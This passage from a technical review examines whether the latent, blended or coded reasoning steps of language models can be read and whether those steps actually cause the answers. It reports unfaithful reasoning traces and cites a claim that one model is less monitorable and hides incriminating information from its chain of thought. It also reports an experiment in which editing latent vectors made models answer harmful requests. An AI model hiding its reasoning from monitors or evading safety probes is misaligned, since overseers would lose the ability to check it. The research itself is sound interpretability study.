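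An experimenter can get words out of a continuous thought in two ways, by applying the output layer to it and looking at softmax(Wh), or by ending latent mode early and letting the model write the remaining steps. Neither lets a person read the thought as they would read a digit. The next step never receives the top word of softmax(Wh), and if a thought holds several options, that word names only one of them. The steps that the model writes after an early switch continue from the thought, and the model might have continued differently in latent mode.

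### Tokens that turned into gibberish

The system that Deng and colleagues built in 2023 had a readable word at every latent step, until further training made the words meaningless. It has three parts, all based on GPT-2:

- A teacher learns to write out the equations that solve a maths problem.
- A student learns to give the answer directly, using some of the teacher's hidden vectors instead of the written equations.
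- An emulator learns to predict those vectors from the question alone, one per layer.

In the Asumi problem, the teacher's vectors differ depending on whether it writes "30 + 25" or "25 + 30". An emulator that minimizes the average error will predict the midpoint between the two, which represents neither solution. The emulator therefore makes a discrete choice at each layer by predicting a word, and then computes the vector from that word's embedding and its own hidden vector. The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium version was trained to predict the corresponding token of the equations at each layer.

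The last stage connects the emulator to the student and trains the combined system on answers alone. An argmax over the words would block the gradient, so Deng and colleagues replace it with a softmax at a temperature of 0.05, without Gumbel noise. They print the most probable words before and after this stage for four problems. For three of them, the words before it were:

| Words before joint training | True equations |
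|---|---|
| 10×2=20 10+20=30 | 10×2=20 10+20=30 |
| 4×2=8 4×8=32 32− initiated=14 | 4×2=8 8×4=32 40−32=8 |
| 16/2=8 8×2=16 16/4=4 | 4/2=2 16/2=8 8×2=16 4×16=64 |

These words resemble the true equations, with some mistakes. After joint training they are gibberish. For the first problem in the table, they begin "rewrite HELPonialrunnerGreek 6 inscribedidget Store". Yet accuracy on the validation problems rose from 11.2% to 21.9%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives the starting accuracy as 9.4%.)

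The four lists of words all begin the same way, although the problems are different. Words that don't vary with the problem can't hold its intermediate results, even if they have been relabelled, like the shuffled codes for handwritten digits, so that "Greek" now stands for something definite. Deng and colleagues also derived answers from the words alone, but don't describe how. Accuracy was 9.4% before joint training, close to the system's own 11.2%, and 9% afterwards, far below the system's 21.9%. So the system's improvement did not come from anything in the top words.

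The result came from the emulator, the part that produces the intermediate steps. On the maths problems, Deng and colleagues kept the student fixed during joint training and trained only the emulator. When they instead fixed the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%.

The softmax let the gradient from the answer reach the choice of words and let the emulator pass on blends of words, and either effect could have helped. A temperature of 0.05 raises each probability to the 20th power before rescaling, so a word with half the probability of the leading one gets less than a millionth of its weight. But two words with close probabilities, such as 0.50 and 0.45, still blend, with weights of 89% and 11%. The emulator can use these proportions to pass on information that can't be read from the top word alone.

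The emulator computes each vector from its own hidden vector as well as from the word, so it could also have learned to ignore the words and carry all the information in the hidden vector. Deng and colleagues didn't test which of these happened. Making the emulator choose a single word would have prevented only the first.

The result still clearly shows the risk of training on answers alone. The words were readable because training supervised them, and they stopped being readable once that supervision ended and training could replace them with whatever worked better. The final system answered about two-thirds as fast as a model that gives the answer immediately, while writing out the reasoning cut the speed to 8% of that model's. But GPT-2 Medium with written reasoning got 44% of the problems right, twice as many as the system with latent steps.

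### Blended tokens with Gumbel noise

Some recent methods lie between written tokens and continuous thoughts. The model feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings instead of sampling one token. For the Asumi problem, the next step would receive an average of the embeddings of "30" and "25", weighted roughly equally.

If the weights are simply the model's probabilities, this process has no randomness, so the model reasons identically every time it receives the same question. That is a problem for reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt each question several times and then makes the steps of its better attempts more likely. Identical attempts leave nothing to compare. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, therefore add Gumbel noise:

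z = softmax((log π + g)/τ)

next input = Σₖ zₖ eₖ

Here πₖ is the probability of token k, eₖ its embedding, gₖ the noise and τ the temperature. This is the usual Gumbel-softmax, but Zhou and colleagues use the noise for exploration and keep the blends when the model runs. One requirement is that a blend should not collapse to a single token. Another, which they call "faithfulness", is that it should preserve the information in the original distribution. This sense of faithfulness is unrelated to whether an interpretation of the step is faithful.

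The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, used a temperature of 0.5. For the three categories in the earlier example, whose noisy logits were 2.1, 0.8 and 2.5, this temperature gives a blend of 30%, 2% and 67%. The model reasons with 64 blended tokens and then writes the rest of its response as ordinary text, so a reader can read everything except the beginning.

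The noise helps with exploration. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model solved 45.3% of problems per attempt and 69.5% at least once in 32 attempts. A version with blends but no noise reached 42.8% and 62.1%. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning in ordinary tokens reached 43.5% and 67.6%, about two points below the noisy model on each measure.

### How likely is a blend?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's steps more or less probable, which requires computing how probable they were. A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write, but not to a blend of tokens.

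Zhou and colleagues get around this by treating the blend as a soft label. For each blended step they maximize

A × Σₖ zₖ log πₖ

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt did than the model's other attempts at the same question. If z were one-hot, this would be the ordinary REINFORCE objective. With the blend above and a positive advantage, it pushes the model's probabilities towards 30%, 2% and 67%, so a successful attempt teaches the model to keep its options open in the same proportions. The expression is a convenient substitute and not the actual likelihood of the blend.

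Sultan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Spatial Reasoning*, use a real likelihood, though not of the blend itself. They train a model that answers questions about the positions of objects in images. At each step they record the noisy scores sₖ = log πₖ + gₖ, which together with the temperature determine the blend. After the model's probabilities change to π′, they ask how much noise would now be needed to get the same scores:

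g′ₖ = sₖ − log π′ₖ

The logarithm of the Gumbel density at g is −g − e^(−g), so the log-likelihood of the recorded scores is

log P = Σₖ (−g′ₖ − exp(−g′ₖ))

The training algorithm needs the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Suppose that an update raises the third category's probability in the same example:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
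| Noise in this draw | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Recorded score | −0.36 | −1.66 | 0.04 |
| New probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Noise needed for the same score | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The log-likelihood rises from −3.77 to −3.55, so the likelihood grows by a factor of e^0.22, or about 1.24. If the step had hard-selected category 3, the factor would have been 0.40/0.23, or about 1.73. The soft version uses all three scores, including the two that the update made less likely.

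Sultan and colleagues also use a small network to set the temperature at every step, based on the model's hidden vector and how uncertain the model is about the next token. On their main benchmark, reinforcement learning with hard tokens reached 45.9% accuracy, blends without this temperature control reached 46.9%, and blends with it reached 49.7%.

### Reading a blended token

Both papers show their soft steps as text. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking the top token of each blend and call the result an approximate interpretation. Sultan and colleagues do much the same for display, and their example reads like normal reasoning about which way a robot will move when its operator presses "forward".

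The top tokens are likely to form fluent text whether or not that text describes the computation. Maddison and colleagues proved in 2016 that the top entry of a Gumbel-softmax sample follows the original distribution at any temperature. Given the steps so far, the top token therefore has the same distribution as a token sampled in the ordinary way. But the next step also receives the other tokens in the blend, and those could lead to the answer instead.

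Reading only the top token of each blend loses more information at some steps than at others. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a single token, such as "Calculate", dominates most blends, so the top token represents them almost completely. The blends are more evenly spread where the problem depends on whether someone bought or repaired something. The reading is therefore least reliable at the steps a reader would most want to check. Sultan and colleagues shade their text by temperature, which helps, but a high temperature can still give a nearly one-hot blend if one token's score is far above the rest.

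Running the trained model with hard tokens would measure the discretization gap. Zhou and colleagues report only the opposite test, in which they took a model trained with ordinary tokens and ran it with blends. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 43.5% to 43.8%. If the model trained with blends lost little accuracy when restricted to its top tokens, the text would be a much better guide to what it does.

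### Codes in place of text

Another approach keeps the steps discrete but replaces words with learned codes. *Token Assorted* (2025) trains a VQ-VAE on written reasoning, with a codebook of 1,024 entries, and compresses each run of 16 text tokens into one code. The language model then trains on examples in which codes replace the beginning of the reasoning, up to a point chosen at random for each example, and the rest stays as text.

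A reader can follow the text in such a mixture directly, but not the codes. A code chosen from 1,024 entries carries 10 bits, less than a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 can carry. There are vastly more than 1,024 possible 16-token passages, so each code has to stand for many of them. Someone who studied a code could at best learn what those passages have in common.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, describe their Discrete Latent Reasoning as the first framework of its kind, although *Token Assorted* had already put learned codes into a language model's reasoning. To produce the codes, they render each written solution as an image and pass it through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading documents, which compresses the page into a short sequence of vectors. They then replace each vector with the nearest of 10,000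 codebook entries. They add a little random noise before this search so that the codes are used more evenly.

The codebook is trained on about a million solutions. A decoder reconstructs the original text from the codes, and a straight-through estimator passes the gradient back to the encoder. During the first epoch, the decoder also trains on the continuous vectors, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. Like Friede and Niepert's dropped shortcuts, this continuous aid is removed before the system is used.

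The language model then learns to use the codes in three stages:

1. Alignment. The model sees the codes followed by the solution in words. Its own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the layers that connect the codes to it.
2. Supervised training. The model learns to respond to a question with the right sequence of codes and then the answer. This is step supervision, with codes as the correct steps.
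3. Reinforcement learning. The model generates its own codes, and training rewards correct answers, proper formatting, and codes whose translation into text helps a second language model to find the answer.

The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four sets of school maths problems. Render-of-Thought is an earlier method that also uses images of written solutions but keeps the steps continuous.

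| Method | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.8 | 0 |
| Written chain-of-thought | 79.3 | 108.4 |
| Coconut | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| Render-of-Thought | 55.4 | 32.0 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, first two stages | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, all stages | 63.2 | 5.4 |

The codes make the reasoning about 20 times shorter but lower accuracy by 16 points. On harder competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model got 54.0% right with about 30 codes and 69.4% with about 311 written tokens. When Chang and colleagues compressed the reasoning further by halving the font size of the rendered text, the average number of codes after the second stage fell from 5.2 to 2.8 and accuracy fell from 57.3% to 51.7%.

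Chang and colleagues credit the discrete codes with providing stable anchors that continuous methods lack. The evidence for this is modest. Coconut did worse here than a model that doesn't reason, so outperforming it is weak evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the codes scored two points higher than Render-of-Thought, with a clear lead on one set of problems and a lower score on another. The two methods also differ in ways other than discreteness, including the encoder. When Chang and colleagues replaced their encoder with the Qwen model's built-in image encoder, accuracy after the second stage fell to 54.2% and the number of codes rose to 31.

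### Reading the codes through a decoder

To follow the reasoning in Discrete Latent Reasoning, people read a translation that the auxiliary decoder produces from the whole sequence of codes, rather than the codes themselves. Chang and colleagues describe each code as an interpretable unit, but they don't say what any individual code means.

In one of their examples, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The model correctly answers $460. The translation calculates 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, then adds them, but it calls her Ethan and mentions "extra comic pays". In other examples, Tom becomes Sarah halfway through, metres become miles, and 45 slices of pizza become 45 people at a party.

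These slips show how the decoder works, although Chang and colleagues regard them as trivial because they don't affect the arithmetic. The decoder receives only the codes, not the question, and six codes with 10,000 options each can hold at most 80 bits. When the codes leave a detail open, the decoder fills in a plausible one, as it learned to do from a million worked solutions. It could fill in a line of arithmetic the same way it fills in a name, and a reader couldn't tell that line from one the codes specified.

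One example suggests that this happens. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and the tree costs $3 a year to maintain. The question is how many years pass before he starts to make money, and the model gives the right answer, 1. According to the translation, the lemons earn 90 × 1.5 = $135, and the yearly total is $135 × 12. The translation leaves out the number of lemons, and nothing in its calculation leads to 1.

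Chang and colleagues call this reconstruction noise and assume that the codes held the correct reasoning. That is possible, but the codes may equally have lacked the large number. The language model still has access to the question when it writes the answer, so it could have worked out directly that two million lemons pay for a tree within a year. In that case, the translation might accurately describe the codes but not how the model got its answer.

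The codebook was trained partly so that a decoder could recover the text from its entries. This ties the translation to the codes more closely than fitting a decoder afterwards to codes that had developed without one. During supervised training, however, a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's errors from affecting how the language model uses the codes, though the decoder keeps adapting to them. Chang and colleagues say that a poorly trained decoder would make only the text worse, and the codes would still work for the model.

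In the third stage, the decoder translates the generated codes into text, and the model's reward depends on how well a frozen language model answers the question with the help of that text. This favours codes whose translation is useful to another model, and removing the reward lowered accuracy on the main problem set from 63.3% to 59.6%. But the frozen model also sees the question, so it can sometimes find the answer even if the translation is poor. Also, a translation that helps the frozen model answer correctly doesn't necessarily describe how the trained model reached its answer.

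On SVAMP, one of the four problem sets, the model that only gives answers got 70.0% right, and Discrete Latent Reasoning got 72.7% right. Since a similar model can solve nearly as many of these problems without the codes, a correct answer next to a sensible translation is weak evidence about the codes. The codes probably matter more on the main set, where the figures are 26.2% and 63.3%. Forcing Discrete Latent Reasoning to stop after a few codes also reduced its accuracy, though this doesn't show that it uses each code in the way the translation suggests.

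All six translations in the paper accompany correct answers. The problems the model gets wrong, which make up more than a third of the main problem set, would be a harder test. For these, a translation that describes the model's reasoning should contain an error that leads to the same wrong answer. If it shows a correct solution instead, the text probably reflects the decoder's training more than the model's reasoning.

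## Intervention tests of whether the steps produce the answer

An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on its steps by replacing one intermediate value, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the new answer with the one the reading predicts. In the notation of *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model agents, the intervention is do(sₖ = s′ₖ) and the new answer is

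a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, sₙ*)

Here q is the question, f is the model and s′ₖ is the replacement for step k. The question and the earlier steps stay the same, and the model recomputes the later ones.

### Trying every digit in ListOps

The correct answer to max[2 9 min[4 7] 0] is 9 whatever digit replaces the intermediate result 4, so the test needs an expression whose answer depends on that result, such as max[2 3 min[4 7] 0]. The original answer there is 4, and replacing the intermediate result with any of the other nine digits should change it. The table compares three hypothetical networks on this second expression.

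| Digit that replaces the inner 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses only the inner digit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| The network ignores the inner digit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The outer max also receives a second copy of the 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Changing the 4 to an 8 should give 8, and it does, even in the network with a second copy. Only a replacement below 4 exposes that side channel. An experimenter who tried a single digit could easily miss it, which is a good reason to try them all.

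The timing of the edit also matters, because in a network like Friede and Niepert's, every node recomputes its digit in each round. Suppose the experimenter writes an 8 at the min node after the first round. In the second round, the outer max uses the 8, but the min node receives 4 and 7 again and returns to 4. In the third round, the outer max returns to 4 as well, so the answer after five rounds is unchanged even though the network used the 8 correctly. To avoid this, the experimenter can hold the 8 in place in every round or insert it after the fourth, when only the last round remains.

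A test also needs to check whether the answer changes to the one the edit implies, not just how often it changes. If the network answers 6 after the edit to 8, the edit has disrupted the computation, but the network hasn't used the 8 as an 8. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses edits with a known target answer and counts only switches to that target, not every loss of performance. In *Breaking the Chain*, one kind of edit corrects a mistake in the model's own intermediate structure, such as a rubric for grading a student's answer. If the grade comes from the rubric, it should change to the sum of the corrected scores.

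### Choosing an edit for a continuous vector

With hard steps, the number of possible edits is finite. An expression with three inner lists has 27 ways to replace one digit and 999 ways to replace one or more. Six codes from a codebook of 10,000 entries have 59,994 ways to replace one code, and a computer could still test them all. But the codes have no assigned meanings, so nobody could say in advance what answer each replacement should give.

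A continuous vector has neither a finite list nor a predicted answer. In the smallest GPT-2 model it has 768 coordinates, and an edit has the form

z′ = z + εv

where v is a direction and ε a size. If the answer stays the same, a different direction or a larger step might have changed it. If the answer changes, the edit may have produced a vector unlike anything in training. Experimenters therefore have to decide which edits are informative, and three studies of latent reasoning chose differently.

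### Perturbing and swapping latent steps

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied Coconut, which feeds a model's last hidden vector back as its next input. They fine-tuned four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and gave each model five latent steps. For comparison, they edited the written chain of thought.

Their first kind of edit used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden vector whether a request is harmful. They looked for the smallest change to the vector that brought the predicted probability of harm below a threshold. The edit succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model then treated a harmful request as harmless and answered it. For the second kind of edit, they gave the model the latent vectors or written reasoning from a different question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and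 counted how often its answer changed. The table gives both results in percent.

| Model | Successful edits, written | Successful edits, latent | Changed answers, written | Changed answers, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 5.0 | 52.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9 | 0 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 9.6 | 62.3 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9 | 0 | 74.9 | 23.1 |

Swapping in written reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy to between 24% and 43%. Two of the models fell to about 25%, roughly what one would expect if they followed the swapped reasoning. Swapping latent vectors changed no model's accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points. Edits meant to change the model's expressed personality showed a similar difference between written reasoning and latent vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors are placeholders and that the base model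 does the reasoning without them.

The swaps are the stronger evidence, because the model itself produced the borrowed vectors. But the models learned to use latent steps on logic puzzles, and these tests used harmful requests and exam questions. A model could depend on its latent steps for the puzzles but not for an exam. Five vectors also leave much less to perturb than a written chain, which usually has many more tokens.

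Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on exam questions for which the correct option was C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test set, C then made up about 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. In a second experiment, they trained the model on questions with added passages that hinted at the right answer. Accuracy approached 100% when similar hints in the test questions favoured the right answer, but fell to 13% without hints and nearly to zero when they favoured a wrong answer. Any model might learn such shortcuts from biased data, so attributing them to the latent steps would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data with written reasoning throughout. The nearest comparison is the first epoch, before the latent steps were introduced. Hints caused far fewer errors then,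 but the later epochs also gave the model more time to learn the shortcut.

### Stopping early and decoding the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first asked whether models need their latent steps. They trained GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with both Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model to reason both in writing and in vectors, and aligns the hidden vectors of the two versions at a key token. Each model had six latent steps, and the researchers ended the latent phase early to see whether the answer changed.

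On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all of them. Models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach the same answer. Yet on ProsQA, the GPT-2 version of Coconut had scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained only to answer immediately.

To find out where that advantage came from, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps, or after written steps. On both sets of puzzles, Coconut was exactly as accurate with immediate answers as with latent steps, and CODI's accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between the two. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on written solutions, not from extra computation at test time. This counts against the claim by Hao and colleagues that Coconut solves these puzzles by exploring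 several paths in its continuous thoughts. However, a model could still do some kind of search while it processes the question.

Stopping early did change the answers on school maths problems. But among the four models that could answer in all three ways, latent steps beat immediate answers by 5.9 points in one, and the difference was at most 2.4 points in either direction in the other three. Part of the harm from stopping early may come from interrupting a model that never learned to answer immediately.

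Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to read the latent steps on the maths problems by applying the output layer to each vector and keeping the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. These three results were the top tokens, in that order, at three of the model's latent positions.

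They wrote a search program that looks for complete solutions of this kind by working backwards from the answer and checking that each number in a calculation appears before its result. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and allowing numbers to come straight from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% when numbers could come from the question and 8% to 17% when they couldn't, because the models' vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. As a check, the program also looked for solutions to unrelated problems. Even the best of five turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the ten tokens don't fit just any solution.

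A known solution doesn't help explain why a model made a mistake, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, which proposes a calculation for each vector and tests it by changing a number in the question. If a vector seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the top number at that position to 40. They tried three such changes for each calculation. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a complete solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when each calculation had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for the Llama version of Coconut.

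These tests resemble the replacement test, but the experimenter edits the question instead of the step. Changing the 3 to a 4 in the question should change both the vector and the final answer, even if the answer doesn't depend on the vector. A successful test therefore shows that the vector tracks the intermediate result, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model uses it.

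### Steering an answer with a latent vector

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again with six latent vectors. A linear map could predict the hidden vectors of a written solution from the latent ones, and the output layer's top token for a latent step matched the written step 38% of the time. They then intervened on the latent vectors directly:

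| Intervention | Changed answers (%) | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7 | −0.12 |
| Turn an early vector towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5 | +0.85 |
| Move an early vector one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1 | +1.02 |
| Use all the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5 | −0.05 |
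| Use the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0 | −4.51 |

Chang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the vectors hold a faithful, compressed version of the reasoning, and that the early ones are "causal hubs". The gradient edit made the target answer about 2.8 times as probable, which shows that a vector can influence the answer. But the edit moves the vector in whatever direction raises that probability most, whether or not the model's own vectors ever vary in that direction. It therefore doesn't show how the model normally produces its answer.

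The other rows suggest that the latent vectors play a weaker role. Removing all of them left almost nine answers in ten unchanged and made the target answer only 14% less probable. Transplanting all the vectors from another problem (the donor) changed one answer in forty. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call this a successful transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the transplants counted as a shift toward the donor, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If 48.3% is the share of transplants that made the donor's answer more likely, it is about what chance would produce.

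They also used their edits to improve the models, with small but consistent accuracy gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points on maths and commonsense questions. For the model on which they tuned the edits, the accuracies listed for the tuning problems are identical to the reported test results, so some of the gain there may come from choosing settings that happened to suit the test. One edit, which is close to a soft discrete step, moves the hidden vector partway towards a blend of token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

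### Why the studies disagree

The three studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Swapping in borrowed latent vectors changed 8% to 23% of answers for Zhang and colleagues and 2.5% for Chang and colleagues, while swapping in borrowed text changed most answers in both studies. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent steps were unnecessary for logic puzzles but somewhat useful in maths. Chang and colleagues emphasize that the vectors contain information about the steps and that editing them can steer the answer, but both facts are consistent with the finding that the model seldom relies on what the vectors ordinarily contain.

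In Chang and colleagues' table, though, removing the vectors changed four times as many answers as replacing them with another problem's. The models may benefit from having extra positions in which to compute, almost regardless of what enters them. To separate the effect of the positions from the effect of their contents, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) introduces a control model that keeps Coconut's latent positions and training schedule but gives each position a fixed learned embedding instead of the previous hidden vector. If patterns that look like search or arithmetic also appear in this model, the chain of vectors can't be producing them.

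Intermediate results may also travel through the transformer's cache, which stores vectors at every latent position for later positions to read through attention. Since each latent position can attend to the question, its cache can hold results that didn't come from the vector it received. *SCIT* (2026) tested this route on simple problems about balls, books and coins, by editing the cache late in the latent phase of a GPT-2 model trained with CODI. With stored values from a matching run, the model gave that run's answer in about 97% of cases, compared with 1.7% with values from a random run. Replacing the hidden vector as well as the cache made no difference.

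This is a side channel like the one attention creates in written reasoning, and an experimenter who edits only the vectors can miss it. But the result doesn't show that the model reasons step by step. By such a late point the cache could already contain the final answer, in which case copying it across would change the output regardless of what the earlier steps did.

The results of intervention tests can also depend on the stage of training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) measures how often a model gives the new correct answer after the facts of a puzzle are edited. During two stages of Coconut's training, this responsiveness fell by 42.3 percentage points while ordinary accuracy rose, so someone tracking only accuracy would have thought that Coconut's reasoning was improving. CODI barely responded at any stage. Its selected checkpoint scored 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, close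 to the 0.003 of a model with no intermediate reasoning.

### Whether readable vectors make discretization unnecessary

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a fairly simple procedure to recover recognizable intermediate results from their models' continuous vectors on maths problems. This rules out the strongest argument for discrete steps, that continuous ones can't be read. They point out that this readability may depend on training with written solutions, and that a model that learned latent reasoning without them might be much harder to read. Step supervision may therefore matter more than discretization for readability. Deng and colleagues' emulator fits this explanation, since its words turned into gibberish once training on answers alone replaced step supervision.

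But reading a number from a vector is less reliable than reading a digit from a hard step, and it leaves more out. The procedure chooses among ten tokens at each position, often needs numbers from the question to complete a calculation, and fails for a substantial share of problems. More importantly, the next step receives everything in the vector, including what the procedure ignores. A hard step passes on only its digit, and an experimenter can replace that digit with each of the others. Discretization is therefore useful mainly because it limits what else a step can contain and makes the step testable, and less because it makes the step readable. It does not establish that the model uses the step, as written reasoning shows.

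### Written steps that matter and written steps that mislead

Written reasoning is fully discrete, and swapping it usually has a large effect. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, swapping changed 95% of answers, but only 30% of the swaps counted as a shift towards the donor's answer, so disruption may explain much of the effect.

More selective edits can give clearer results. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding how to navigate. The experimenters changed "turn left" to "turn right" in the reasoning and left the image, instructions and scene description unchanged. They conclude that the text drives the decision that follows it. This is good evidence that the decision depends on the text, but the edit changes the conclusion of the reasoning, not an intermediate step. A model that ignored its earlier analysis and copied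 the last direction it had written would also pass this test.

A replacement test also can't detect a factor that the written steps leave out, because there is no step to edit. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which factors that influenced a model's answer never appeared in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

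### Training on the wrong reasoning

If written steps are useful because of their meaning, a model that learns from meaningless steps should do badly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes in a 30 × 30 grid. They trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a path to the goal and a record of how the A* search algorithm found it. A* explores cells in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The algorithm has exact rules, so a program can replay the record that a model writes and detect any illegal step.

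Even models trained on correct search records sometimes found a valid path after producing an invalid record. In one type of maze, 97.7% of valid paths came with a valid record, compared with 81.1% in another type that allows loops. Records were also less often valid on harder problems. In a separate experiment with training records of up to 3,500 tokens, only 51.8% of valid paths came with a valid record on problems whose correct record had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

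Valmeekam and colleagues then paired every training maze with the search record of a different maze, while keeping the correct path. The resulting models never produced a valid record for the maze they were given. They still solved 83.3% of the first type of maze, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct records and 10.0% for models trained on paths alone. On mazes with loops, they solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for models trained on correct records. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the training records came from other mazes, and recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent records help a model more than correct ones.

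Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, did not reliably make the records more accurate. The model trained with correct records on mazes with loops went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its valid paths that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on the other type of maze, that share stayed high.

The results partly extend to models that had already learned language. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, describes question-answering experiments in which fine-tuning on incorrect reasoning with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct reasoning.

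Puduppully and colleagues got a different result with grade-school maths. They trained small transformers on artificial word problems whose exact structure they knew, with up to 15 operations in training and up to 23 in testing. They tried correct solutions, solutions to other problems, and solutions with the words of the opening sentences in random order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering 0 would score about 15%.

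| Solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A solution to another problem was worse here than no solution. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems, which the model can solve without useful steps. On longer problems, the content of the solution matters a great deal, so the maze result is not a general law. But useful steps don't have to be readable. No solution from the models with jumbled steps passed Puduppully and colleagues' checks, yet with 30% of the sentences jumbled, a model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as a model without steps. The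 jumbled text still contains the right names and numbers, and the model may be able to use them in any order.

Even when the model was trained only on correct solutions, its correct answers came with invalid solutions more often on longer problems. The share was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity from the problem, which a reader would notice only by comparing each line with the question.

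An invalid solution can still be faithful. In one problem, the number of organs in each manatee is the number of salivary glands plus the number of ilea, or Q + w. The number of manatees in each salt marsh, A, happens to equal Q. If the model writes A + w, the line is invalid but the total is right, and the model may in fact have added A and w. Puduppully and colleagues say they measure validity, not faithfulness. Neither they nor Valmeekam and colleagues replaced a written step to see whether the answer changed accordingly. Their training experiments show that a model can succeed with meaningless steps, but do not establish that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them.

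Puduppully and colleagues did, however, change the question, and the results showed that earlier researchers had misread the model's solutions. Those researchers had inferred that the model plans ahead because its solutions normally contain only the quantities needed for the answer. But all the training solutions also contained only the needed quantities, and every training question asked about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When the question was changed to ask about an earlier quantity in the same problem, the share of correct answers with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the chain for the original question, which the model had continued to compute.
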